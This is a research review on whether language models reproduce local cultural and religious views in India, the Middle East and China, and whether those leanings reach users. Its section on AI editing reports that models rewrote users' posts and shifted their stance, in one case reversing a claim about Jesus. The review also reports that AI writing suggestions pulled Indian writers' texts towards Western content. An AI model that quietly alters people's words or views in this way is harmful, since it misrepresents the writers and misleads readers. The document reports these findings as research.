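Zahraei and colleagues found that switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered models' fit with local views by 0.050 on average. Nearly every model got worse, including those built for Arabic. Many people expect the opposite, for example that a model will express Egyptian views more faithfully in Arabic than in English, because the Arabic text in its training data comes mostly from Arabic speakers.

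That average appears to give each language equal weight, although Arabic is the language for 14 of the 16 countries. The loss was 0.016 to 0.033 for Arabic, 0.036 to 0.092 for Persian and 0.054 to 0.076 for Turkish, depending on the form of the question. With every country weighted equally, the average loss is about 0.03.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that prompting in local languages usually made models' answers more representative of each country's opinions. They tested eight models on 144 World Values Survey questions in ten countries, with three kinds of prompt: a plain question, an instruction to answer as a member of the country, and the same instruction with five examples of the country's real results. Using the language of the national questionnaire improved the representativeness score in over 82% of the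 240 combinations of model, country and prompt, compared with the roughly 50% expected if language made no difference.

The gains were modest. For China, the average score for a plain question rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese, and for Germany from 0.841 in English to 0.861 in German. An English instruction to answer as a Chinese or German person gave almost exactly the same scores (0.836 and 0.861), although the paper's abstract describes language as more effective than existing methods. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The open-weight Llama 3 gained at most about 0.01 from the change of language in five of its six comparisons for China and Germany. These two countries also seem to be favourable examples, since the local language improved 45 of their 48 scores, compared with about four in five for the other eight countries.

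| | Zahraei and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 26, with up to 32 billion parameters where known | Eight, with at least 35 billion parameters where known |
| Languages | Arabic, Persian, Turkish | Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Vietnamese |
| Translation of the questions | By the model Claude, checked by bilingual speakers | From the survey's own questionnaires |
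| What the model had to do | Choose an answer | Estimate the percentage for each answer |
| What the score compares | One answer with the national average | The whole distribution of answers |
| Effect of the local language | Loss of 0.050 | Average gain of about 0.02 for China and Germany |

Any of these differences could explain the opposite results. Small models often handle languages other than English less well, and Zahraei and colleagues say they cannot separate poor knowledge of the culture from poor command of the language. Liu and colleagues included only languages that the models support. They also included only countries where the World Values Survey used a single language, so that everyone in a country had answered the same version. That rule excludes multilingual countries like India.

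A language can also suggest a country. Japanese points clearly to Japan, but Arabic could point to any of the 14 countries in the Middle Eastern study. When prompted in Arabic, the models gave the same answer for all 14 countries on 66.5% of questions, up from 46.5% in English, even though the prompt named the country. The surveys show real differences between these countries, so the Arabic prompts hid some of the variety that appeared in English.

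There is little evidence from South Asia. *Mind the Gap* found that using the local language brought Gemma's answers somewhat closer to Sri Lankan opinion, but this is a single case. The most detailed test of Hindi comes from a study of models that Indian developers made for Indian users.

### Indian models with foreign foundations

In *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026), the researchers compared six Indian models with six global ones. They chose 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indians and Americans differ, and measured whether each model's probabilities were closer to Indian or American answers. To remove any preference for a position in the list, they averaged the results over up to 24 orders of the options. They then calculated

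lean = (similarity to Indians − similarity to Americans) / (1 − similarity between Indians and Americans),

which runs from −1 for a fully American answer to 1 for a fully Indian one.

In English, none of the 11 models in this test leaned significantly towards Indian opinion. Three of the Indian models, Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda, leaned significantly towards American opinion, and the other three were close to neutral. Sarvam-M's lean was −0.22, further towards the United States than that of the French model it is based on. The twelfth model, GPT-4o, is missing because OpenAI does not provide the necessary probabilities.

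Prompts made little difference. Telling the Indian models to answer as an average person in India raised their lean towards Indian opinion by 0.02 on average, and asking everything in Hindi raised it by 0.06. In Hindi, Aryabhatta and Gajendra did lean that way, but only by 0.07 and 0.04.

The measure can make an uncertain model look Indian, which may affect these results. One question asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, while 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose that answer. Sarvam-M is closer to the Americans partly because they agree more among themselves. A model that spread its probability evenly would look Indian on this question, because Indians' answers were spread widely over all the options, including 19% under "refused". The models' slight shift towards Indian answers when prompted in Hindi could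 therefore mean that they became less certain. This is quite possible, since Agarwal and colleagues found that most of them followed Hindi instructions poorly.

The Sarvam-M result is harder to dismiss, because nothing suggests that its 98% reflects Indian opinion. But the 94 questions cover subjects such as foreign governments and alcohol as well as values, so the result does not show whose views these models express on religion.

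A regional model can inherit views from the model it was built on. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so a company may download an open-weight model and continue training it on text in local languages. This adjusts parameters that already contain associations learned from a huge amount of mostly English text. If there is much less of the new text, the model may learn to express much the same opinions in a local language such as Hindi.

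At least five of the six Indian models began in this way.

| Indian model | Model it came from | Accuracy on Indian customs, original model | Accuracy, Indian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajendra 7B | Llama 2 7B | 57% | 45% |
| Airavata 7B | Llama 2 7B | 57% | 52% |
| Aryabhatta 8B | Gemma 7B | 50% | 53% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | Mistral 3.1 24B | 81% | 79% |
| Nanda 10B | Llama 3 | Not compared | Not compared |
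| Krutrim-2 12B | Probably none | Not compared | Not compared |

The accuracy figures come from 46 multiple-choice questions, such as which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. The last column is slightly higher than the one before it for Aryabhatta and lower for the other three, which suggests that training in India did not add much cultural knowledge. On questions about Indian etiquette that named the country but gave no other hint, Sarvam-M scored 35%, compared with 61% for the original Mistral model. Sarvam-M accepted passing the salt with the left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful.

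The Indian developers often started from base models, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the Indian models with the original companies' instruction-tuned versions, so these are not strict before-and-after comparisons. Some of the losses may come from weaker instruction training, which would make a model worse at any kind of test.

The training material helps to explain why so little changed. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra used machine translations of English instructions and answers. A translated answer about family life teaches a model Hindi words for an opinion first expressed in English. *Fluent but Foreign* suggests that even genuine Hindi text may be too scarce to outweigh the original training.

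Inheritance from a foreign base model cannot fully explain the lean towards American opinion. Krutrim-2 leaned that way too, although Agarwal and colleagues believe that its Indian developer trained it from scratch. Web text that comes mostly from Western users could produce the same lean. In that case, replacing the foreign base model would help only if the developer also had enough text by Indians about their own lives.

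### Training on survey answers

A more direct approach is to train a model on people's survey answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested this in September 2026 with three open-weight models: the American Gemma 3, the Polish Bielik and the Chinese Qwen 3. Each model answered as 63 kinds of people, defined by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age group and education. For each kind of person, the researchers asked each model 100 times how important God was on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared the results with the answers of similar people in the World Values Survey.

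The errors were large before any extra training. About 37% of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education chose 10, but Bielik chose 5 for them 90% of the time. The distance between the men's answers and Bielik's was 0.365, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible result). Qwen had the largest average distance for any country, 0.436, when answering as people from China, where it was made.

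The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the survey answers of the five kinds of people it represented worst. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The training needed fewer than 1,200 examples and 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. They left out the question about God so that a model could not improve simply by memorising the answer.

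For Bielik, the distance on the question about God fell by 16.8%, and it fell for all five target groups. A reduction of that size would bring a distance of 0.365 down to about 0.30, so most of the error would remain. But the training material didn't include this question, so the improvement suggests that answers about other subjects contain some information about people's religious views.

Before training, the groups that Bielik represented worst were elderly Americans. Afterwards, they were elderly Chinese people. The researchers conclude that the training redistributed the bias rather than removing it.

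A general shift towards religious answers would produce this pattern. A model that answered 5 for everyone would be 1.7 points below the American average of 6.7 and 2.2 points above the Chinese average of 2.8. If training moved all its answers up to 6, the American error would shrink to 0.7 and the Chinese error would grow to 3.2. The model would score better on the groups in its training data without having learned to distinguish them from other groups.

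The same danger exists within a country. A developer who trains a model on the answers of Indian Muslims should also check its answers for Hindus, Sikhs and Christians, and its answers to questions on which these groups disagree.

The content of the training text may matter more than its language. The fine-tuning paper cites a study by Jinnai in which a model trained on English text with Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese text with Western norms. If this holds for Hindi, Indian developers would gain more from training on English essays by Indians about their own lives than on Hindi translations of American essays.

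### Opinions that change over time

Survey answers also go out of date. Two studies from autumn 2026 found that models are fairly good at describing a country's opinions at one point in time, but poor at describing how those opinions have changed.

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,360 cases in which pollsters asked the same question in the same country in two different years. The cases covered 72 countries between 1985 and 2022, and 99 of the 408 questions concerned religion or national identity. Six models, including Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, estimated the distribution of answers for each year. The two prompts for each case differed only in the date.

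Where opinion had changed noticeably, both of a model's estimates were closer to the same year's survey in 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. When the prompt gave no year, the most recent survey was the best match less than half the time. Adding the year brought little or no improvement on average, but it helped for older surveys when opinion had changed a great deal since.

On World Values Survey questions where opinion had hardly changed, the models did about equally well in Western countries and in the Middle East and North Africa. Where opinion had changed strongly, they were accurate for both years in 35% of Western cases but only about 16% of cases from the Middle East, North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. The regional gap was smaller in the other survey programme that Saha and colleagues used.

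Daryani and colleagues found a similar problem on the cultural map. When the prompt gave no date, the models' answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. For countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically captured 45% to 68% of the movement. Most countries in the study had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get a country's general direction right without information specific to that country.

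India is a good test because it was one of six countries whose values clearly reversed direction. Claude was the only model whose estimates for India turned sharply at the right time, but they moved less than half as far as Indian opinion had. The map combines the importance of God with nine other subjects, so the reversal may not be about religion.

Pew's question about whether morality requires belief in God is a clearer example. Indian agreement rose from 70% in 2013 to 85% in 2025, a change of 0.15 on Saha and colleagues' scale, which they would class as strong. For strong changes, the models were within 0.10 of the survey for both years in only 23% to 37% of cases.

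Even that standard is lenient. A model that gave 78% for both years would pass, with errors of eight points in 2013 and seven in 2025, despite missing the change entirely. A model whose answers showed India becoming more secular, like most countries on the map, would also get the direction wrong.

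## Do models from different developers share one worldview?

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models in late 2026, although Western companies such as Meta and Mistral have also released some. The shift toward Chinese models was already visible in 2025. Ito and Takaguchi (2025) calculated in *Exporting Ideologies via AI* that users had downloaded Alibaba's public models 440 million times by the end of July 2025. By then, developers had also built more new models on Alibaba's Qwen than on Meta's Llama.

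The 2025 search for the closest respondents covered only small models from Meta, Google and Mistral, so it can show at most that models from three Western companies resembled the same people. Evidence for a single worldview has to come from models by a wider range of developers.

### Agreement, narrowness and lean

"Models share one worldview" can mean that models agree with one another, that each gives a narrower range of answers than people do, or that they all lean the same way compared with people. Each of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose half of a population gives a religious answer to a question and half gives a secular one. The table shows how often two imaginary models give the religious answer.

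| Model F | Model G | Do they agree? | Is the range too narrow? | Do both lean the same way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 0% | 100% | No | Yes, for both | No |
| 10% | 40% | Only partly | Mainly for F | Yes, towards secular |
| 0% | 0% | Yes | Yes, for both | Yes, towards secular |

The word "single" applies only to the last row. This matters to users who get a one-sided answer, because they can get the other side from the other model in the second row's case but not in the last row's.

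The evidence is strongest that real models share a lean, especially towards personal freedom. There is also good evidence that each model's default answers are too narrow. The evidence that models agree with one another is much more mixed.

### Twenty-five models on the cultural map

In 2026 The Economist asked 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey and plotted their answers on the survey's cultural map. According to the extracts and commentary in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), most landed in the secular, self-expressive corner, generally further out than the countries in that corner. The exception was Grok, whose answers favored personal freedom but were more traditional than those of nearly every country.

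The models were also far apart on the chart. The investor Tunguz (2026) concluded from it that a model's developer predicts its position less well than its training does. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese DeepSeek R1 had almost the same position, as did Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash. DeepSeek R1 and its successor, V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the models' range from traditional to secular.

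Tunguz picked these pairs because they are striking, so they may not be typical. A proper test would compare the average distance between models from the same country with that between models from different countries. Some of the scatter may be noise, since Nguyen and Ahmad found that a change of tone alone could move a model a long way on this map. Noise would make the models look more different than they are, but it would not explain why most of them fall in the same corner of the map.

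When The Economist asked about particular controversies, the widely used models all took the same side on same-sex marriage but disagreed sharply about Taiwan's independence. ChatGPT broadly agreed that children should learn that gender identity can differ from biological sex, Grok objected, and Claude gave arguments for both sides. On questions from a survey of American voters, most models leaned left. Grok was as liberal as the others on social issues, despite its traditional position on the map. A model can therefore favour religion without being conservative about sex or gender, so "Western secular outlook" may combine two leanings that developers could change separately.

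A model's training text can strongly affect its opinions. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, rated God as extremely important and described itself as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". Current developers all use text from the modern internet, which could give their models similar opinions even if the companies never copied one another.

### How models describe political figures

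Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) found clear differences between models from different parts of the world, a result that seems to contradict The Economist's conclusion. Their study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, appeared in a journal in 2026 and covered 19 models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek.

The researchers asked each model to "tell me about" 3,991 political figures, without asking for its opinion of them, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. They then showed the model its own description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, and it avoids the tendency of some models to favour answer A in multiple-choice questions.

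The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They also labelled each figure with political positions from a set of 61, such as support for minority groups or nationalisation. They used a model's average rating of the figures with each label as a profile of its ideology.

A single dimension, running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation between these profiles. Two models made for Arabic speakers, Jais and Silma, were at the conservative end. Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, human rights and minority groups. The widest gaps were between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were much more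 favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's model was the most progressive of the American ones, and xAI's Grok was the least. In China, Baidu's model was closer to official positions than Alibaba's, perhaps because Baidu builds mainly for the domestic market.

### Why the two results can both be true

Buyl and colleagues provide evidence against full agreement between models, but not against a lean that all the models share. They compared models only with one another, and before comparing regions they subtracted each label's average rating across all regions, which removes whatever the models have in common. Suppose Western models give champions of minority rights an average of 0.80 and Chinese models 0.70. Subtracting the midpoint leaves +0.05 and −0.05, so the two groups appear on opposite sides of zero even though both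 approve of these politicians. The Economist placed models on a map of human populations, where a shared lean is visible.

How much models differ also depends on the subject. Governments care much more about how a chatbot describes their leaders and opponents than about whether it approves of divorce. Models from different developers could therefore describe political figures differently and still give similar answers about divorce.

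Language explains part of the regional difference. Buyl and colleagues found that the divisions between regions largely matched those between the regions' main languages, and they could not prompt every model in all six languages. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, compared GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama on 260 World Values Survey questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. An American and a Chinese model asked a question in the same language may give more similar answers than one model asked it in two languages.

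State-controlled media may be one reason. The Economist's article describes a study by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' answers in its language were to its government. *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world*, published by Christian Daily International, reports that a state-backed Chinese laboratory now offers training text designed to fit "mainstream Chinese values" in languages including Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. If developers in several countries used this text, their models could come to share a slant in those languages that they lack in English.

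Buyl and colleagues do not call any of the models biased because they argue, following the philosophers Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, that bias cannot be measured from a neutral position. What counts as neutral depends on culture and ideology. They prefer the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's idea of a democracy in which openly different viewpoints compete, and they want regulators to require transparency and prevent monopolies instead of enforcing neutrality. Their argument about neutrality is a good reason to distrust any government that claims to have defined a neutral chatbot. But competition between models offers a real choice only on questions where the models differ, so it would not remove a leaning they all share.

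### Chinese models on morality and religion

A developer's country does not appear to determine a model's outlook, at least on moral questions. Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models, like American ones, were closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion. Models and Americans were more accepting than Chinese respondents of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment and claiming government benefits illegally. These questions contributed most to the result. Chinese models even rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable, on average, than American models did.

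Prompting in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, brought the answers only a little closer to Chinese people's. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) also found that the answers of the models it tested were closer to Americans' overall. Prompts could move GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 towards Chinese answers, but they could not move the two DeepSeek models. Haslett and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including English training text, training on the output of American models, and the common practice of training models to be "harmless". The last cause would fit their finding that models, like Americans, put great weight on avoiding harm to others.

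There is less evidence on religion itself. The Star's *China’s Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models* (2025) reports that Qwen and DeepSeek R1 ranked in the top six for how well their answers fitted a Christian worldview. Gloo, an American company that sells AI products to churches, produced the ranking, which doesn't cover Buddhism or Islam. The result is still evidence that models from an officially atheist state aren't necessarily the least religious.

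Models also seem to share some preferences between faiths. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), the AllFaith consortium's study of religious conversion, compares replies about moving from one religion to another with replies about the reverse move. It found leanings for and against particular faiths, and Axios reports that every model tested had them. The paper does not call these differences bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts and how much they demand of them. A sensible adviser might be more cautious about a faith that is hard to leave. But the models lean in the same direction, which is good evidence of a shared preference.

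### Faiths that are sensitive in China

Chinese and Western models differ most clearly in which subjects they will discuss. Pan and Xu, in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), gave nine models 145 requests for information about politically sensitive subjects. Twelve of the requests were about religion, including Falun Gong, the Dalai Lama, underground Catholic churches and the demolition of churches in Zhejiang, and 23 were about ethnic issues, mostly involving Uyghurs and Tibetans.

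Baichuan's refusal rate was 60 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5's. The gap was about 32 points for Baidu's Ernie Bot and 10 for ChatGLM, while none of the non-Chinese models differed significantly from GPT-3.5. Baichuan refused questions about democratic movements most often, followed by ethnic issues and protests, then religion. On 30 less sensitive questions, Chinese and most non-Chinese models gave answers of similar length, so the Chinese models were not just worse at answering questions in general.

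Pan and Xu wrote the questions in 2023. Newer Chinese models differ from one another. *R1dacted* (2025) found strong censorship in DeepSeek R1's answers to 10,030 prompts, but Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of them. That count would miss answers that avoid the subject without refusing, which *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "soft" censorship to distinguish it from outright refusal, or "hard" censorship.

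Researchers also disagree about how much of R1's censorship remains when someone else runs the model. *Relative Bias* (2025) compared answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and found that R1 stood out from other models on DeepSeek's own website but not on Amazon's servers. According to *Bilingual Bias*, however, other researchers found that the censorship persisted across languages and passed to models trained on R1's output. The findings may conflict because the researchers asked different questions. The answer matters to Tibetan Buddhists and Uyghur Muslims because a developer in another country could build a chatbot on a Chinese model without knowing which subjects it avoids.

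The tests of censorship don't compare models' answers with those of believers, so they can't show whose religious opinions Chinese models resemble. A Chinese model could refuse to describe Falun Gong or discuss the Dalai Lama and still answer Pew's questions about respect for other religions the same way Llama does.

### Similar sentences

The best-known evidence that models agree comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 real requests with many possible good answers, such as slogans and product descriptions, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They used a program to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of responses, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

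When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 was almost as similar to GPT-4o (0.81) as to Alibaba's Qwen-Max (0.82). DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also used some of the same phrases when writing an advertisement for phone cases.

These numbers are less striking when compared with a fair baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues measured the similarity of responses that answered the same request with different ideas in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, because such texts share a topic, a format and a style. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original experiments. The repetition is therefore real,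 but a similarity of 0.71 between two models' responses may show only that both answered the same request.

The original paper's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of responses, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in responses from 43 of the original open-weight models. 90% of the responses contained a river and only 3% involved weaving, which is more agreement than the original description suggests. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

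Even a high similarity score would not show that models share values. "Marriage between faiths strengthens a community" and "Marriage between faiths weakens a community" could easily score as similar because they differ by only one word. Jiang and colleagues therefore provide much weaker evidence about shared opinions on religion than about repetitive writing.

### When people choose between answers

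Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested values more directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose between four answers to each. For most requests, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of an axis of the cultural map, one was balanced, and one was Llama 3.3's default. For example, a person struggling with a loss might receive comfort that draws on faith or comfort that does not mention faith.

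The researchers scored each choice from 0 (traditional or survival) to 1 (secular or self-expressive), leaving out the Llama default, and averaged the scores for each person. In every country, people's averages were spread widely around the balanced point. Then 21 models answered the same requests in English, and a program based on GPT-4o scored their answers. Every model's answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' answers fitted only 41% of people's preferences.

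The spread among people is partly chance. About 70% of the requests concerned the two axes, so each person made roughly seven relevant choices per axis. Someone who chose at random between the three scored answers would have an expected average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√(1/6) / √7 = 0.15.

About a third of such people would therefore score below 0.35 or above 0.65 even with no preference. Each model's score is steadier because it came from all 60 requests. The comparison exaggerates how much more people vary than models do, but chance cannot explain why all 21 models fell on the same side of the balanced point.

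The 41% figure should also be interpreted cautiously, because Zhang and colleagues counted people as represented if they scored at or above the lowest model score on each axis. A person more secular than every model therefore counts as represented.

Their evidence that individual models give too narrow a range of answers is stronger. When they drew four answers separately from the same model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one favoured survival values 30% of the time. When they instead asked for all four at once with the instruction to "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. The models could produce traditional answers but rarely did so by default. One model with this instruction also gave better material for training on varied preferences than ordinary answers from all 21 models together, so adding more developers does not necessarily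 add more points of view.

The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. Zhang and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it matters for India because the same model could give answers with different leanings to the same request in English and in Hindi.

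## Do the models' views reach the people who use them?

A lean that many models share would matter little if it appeared only in tests. Shankar and colleagues' warning about minorities depends on four further claims: a model's survey answers predict what it writes for ordinary users, people use models for subjects that touch on religion and identity, the model's text changes what those people write or believe, and minority views lose ground as a result.

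Some harms can occur even if part of this chain of claims fails. For example, a Muslim who gets a stereotyped answer has reason to complain even if nobody's opinion changes. But chatbots can spread a "hegemonic worldview" only if every claim in the chain holds.

### From a survey answer to other kinds of writing

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) compared the opinions models state with the way they edit other people's writing. The researchers had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Eight of the models were open-weight, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was also in the 2025 search for the closest respondents in Asia.

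For the improvement task, the researchers used real Twitter posts on six topics, only one of which, atheism, concerned religion. They took up to 200 posts on each side of a topic and had each model edit every post 15 times, using three wordings of the request. Five programs then scored the posts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing them with posts whose position was already known. The bias of an edit is the score after editing minus the score before.

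On average, Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to five of the six topics, including feminism, and less favourable to the sixth, atheism. The other models mostly showed similar patterns.

The researchers also had each model write its opinion on each topic. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and its editing bias was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in bias. If the calculation used one point for each of five models and six topics, the true correlation could be between about 0.06 and 0.67. That range is probably too narrow, because the models behaved so similarly that the 30 points are not independent.

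The relationship was reversed on atheism, the only religious topic in the task. The models expressed a positive opinion of atheism when asked directly, but tended to make other people's posts less favourable to it when editing them. A survey of the models' opinions would therefore have wrongly predicted the direction of their editing bias.

A simpler explanation for the atheism result may be that the models made mocking posts more polite. Christian Daily International's *AI editing tools could shift public opinion by quietly rewriting users' words* reports that Alibaba's Qwen changed a post reading "Jesus is not dead, he wasn't real!" to say that he was real. The main analysis left out such reversals because a user would be unlikely to publish them. But if many of the posts supporting atheism are similarly mocking, an edit that only made them more polite could also make them look less atheist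 to the scoring programs. Tsirtsis and colleagues showed that the scores respond to ideological instructions in the expected direction, which suggests that they measure opinion, though they may also measure tone.

The company that runs a model can also change its leaning. X has a feature that uses Grok to explain posts, and Tsirtsis and colleagues tested it on posts about abortion using X's published instructions. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced this to a single guideline from X. An Indian company that builds an app on Llama can add its own guidelines, so a survey of the downloaded model may not describe what the app's users see.

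A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could take a model's answers to Pew's questions on interfaith marriage and neighbours, then ask the same model to edit posts by Indians on those subjects and to advise people facing such decisions. If the answers predicted the edits and the advice, surveys would give useful warning of views that reach users. So far there is only modest evidence that they do.

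### Who asks chatbots about religion

There is better evidence that people ask chatbots about religion. According to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026), OpenAI analysed requests from September 2025 to September 2026 and estimated that ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion a week. The table converts the reported percentages into weekly numbers of requests.

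| Religion | Share of religious requests | Approximate requests a week |
|---|---|---|
| Islam | 45% | 31.5 million |
| Christianity | 34% | 23.8 million |
| Hinduism | 4% | 2.8 million |
| Judaism | 2% | 1.4 million |
| Buddhism | 1% | 0.7 million |
| Everything else | 14% | 9.8 million |

About 22 million of the weekly requests were for help studying religious texts. Another 16 million concerned practices and holidays, and a similar number concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. A model's outlook probably matters most in the last group, although it could also affect which commentary the model uses to explain a verse.

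Seventy million messages a week about religion are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts the total in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 17.5 billion a week, so about one message in 250 was about religion. The share may be lower now, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the product more often over time. ChatGPT also had over 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so at most about one user in ten made a religious request in a given week, even if each request came from a different person. DeRose's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026) likewise describes a small but devoted group in the United States.

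However, this count probably leaves out many conversations in which a model's outlook on religion matters. Wingate and colleagues tested questions such as how to save a marriage, which don't mention religion. An Indian who asks whether to marry someone her parents dislike may be asking about caste or faith without naming either.

The figures also group requests by the religion they concern, not the user's own. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* notes that some people may be trying to learn about other faiths. Most Muslims live outside the West, so Islam's large share suggests that many requests come from non-Western countries, but it doesn't show how many come from India or Indonesia.

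Small religions are even harder to find in the data. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asks how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism. The same question applies to Jains, Daoists, followers of local religions in Asia, and minorities within the large religions. Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, interviewed Raza Merchant, who founded a chatbot for Shia Muslims because he thought general-purpose models often lacked the context to answer them accurately. Merchant has a commercial interest in this complaint, but it is plausible. Sunnis are about 85% of the world's Muslims, so a model that always gave the most common Sunni ruling would be wrong for most Shias even if it was right for most people who asked about Islam.

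All of these numbers are for a proprietary product. OpenAI can count requests because they pass through its servers. Nobody can count all the requests to open-weight models, because anyone can run a copy on a private computer or inside an app. Download figures, such as the 440 million for Alibaba's models, show demand from developers but not what people ask the models. To find out how much Indians, Indonesians or Nigerians use open-weight models for religious questions, researchers would need records from companies whose apps use them, or surveys of the apps' users.

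### Writing with suggestions

An experiment with Indian users provides the best evidence that a model can change what people outside the West write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and randomly assigned each person to write either with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o or alone.

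| | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Indians | 36 | 24 |
| Americans | 29 | 29 |

Each person wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday. The fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, which the researchers included to bring out values such as individualism. When a participant stopped typing for a tenth of a second, the program requested a suggestion and showed it in grey after the participant's own words. The participant could accept it by pressing tab, but had to type at least one character before getting another, so no one could fill the page by pressing tab alone.

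With suggestions, the Indians' writing became more like the Americans'. Its content shifted, for example towards Western foods, and its style changed too. Indians described their own food and festivals more as a Western outsider would. The suggestions saved both groups time, but the Americans gained more.

The researchers illustrate this with an imaginary user who means to name the Bollywood actor Shah Rukh Khan. The program suggests Sylvester Stallone, and the user accepts because they think Stallone is great too. The user's opinion of Shah Rukh Khan hasn't changed, but the text doesn't mention him. People who read many such texts would get a false impression of who Indians admire.

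Users also have less control over suggestions of this kind than over a chatbot's answers. They can ask a chatbot for a Muslim or an Indian point of view, though the results are uneven. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people usually can't give instructions to a model inside an email program or a word processor.

Random assignment makes it likely that the suggestions caused the changes, but the experiment was small. For a measure with one value per person, comparing 36 Indians with 24 others gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The same comparison would miss a difference of 0.3 standard deviations about four times out of five. Small experiments that detect an effect tend to overestimate it, so a larger experiment would probably find a smaller shift.

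The participants were also unusual, in that all but one of the Indians reported speaking English, whereas fewer than 1% of Pew's interviews in India were in English. The experiment compared Indians with Americans, so it cannot show whether suggestions make Indian Muslims or Christians write more like Hindus. Researchers could use the festival question to test this if enough people from each religion took part.

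Finally, the experiment measured participants' writing only while the suggestions were available. They weren't asked to write without suggestions after the four texts, so the results don't show whether any change in how they write lasts once the tool is gone.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested many more texts and mostly open-weight models, but no user decided whether to accept the edits. Writers might reject an edit that changed their position, but they could easily miss a slight change of emphasis. The posts were also in English and included subjects such as Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

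### Advice about faith

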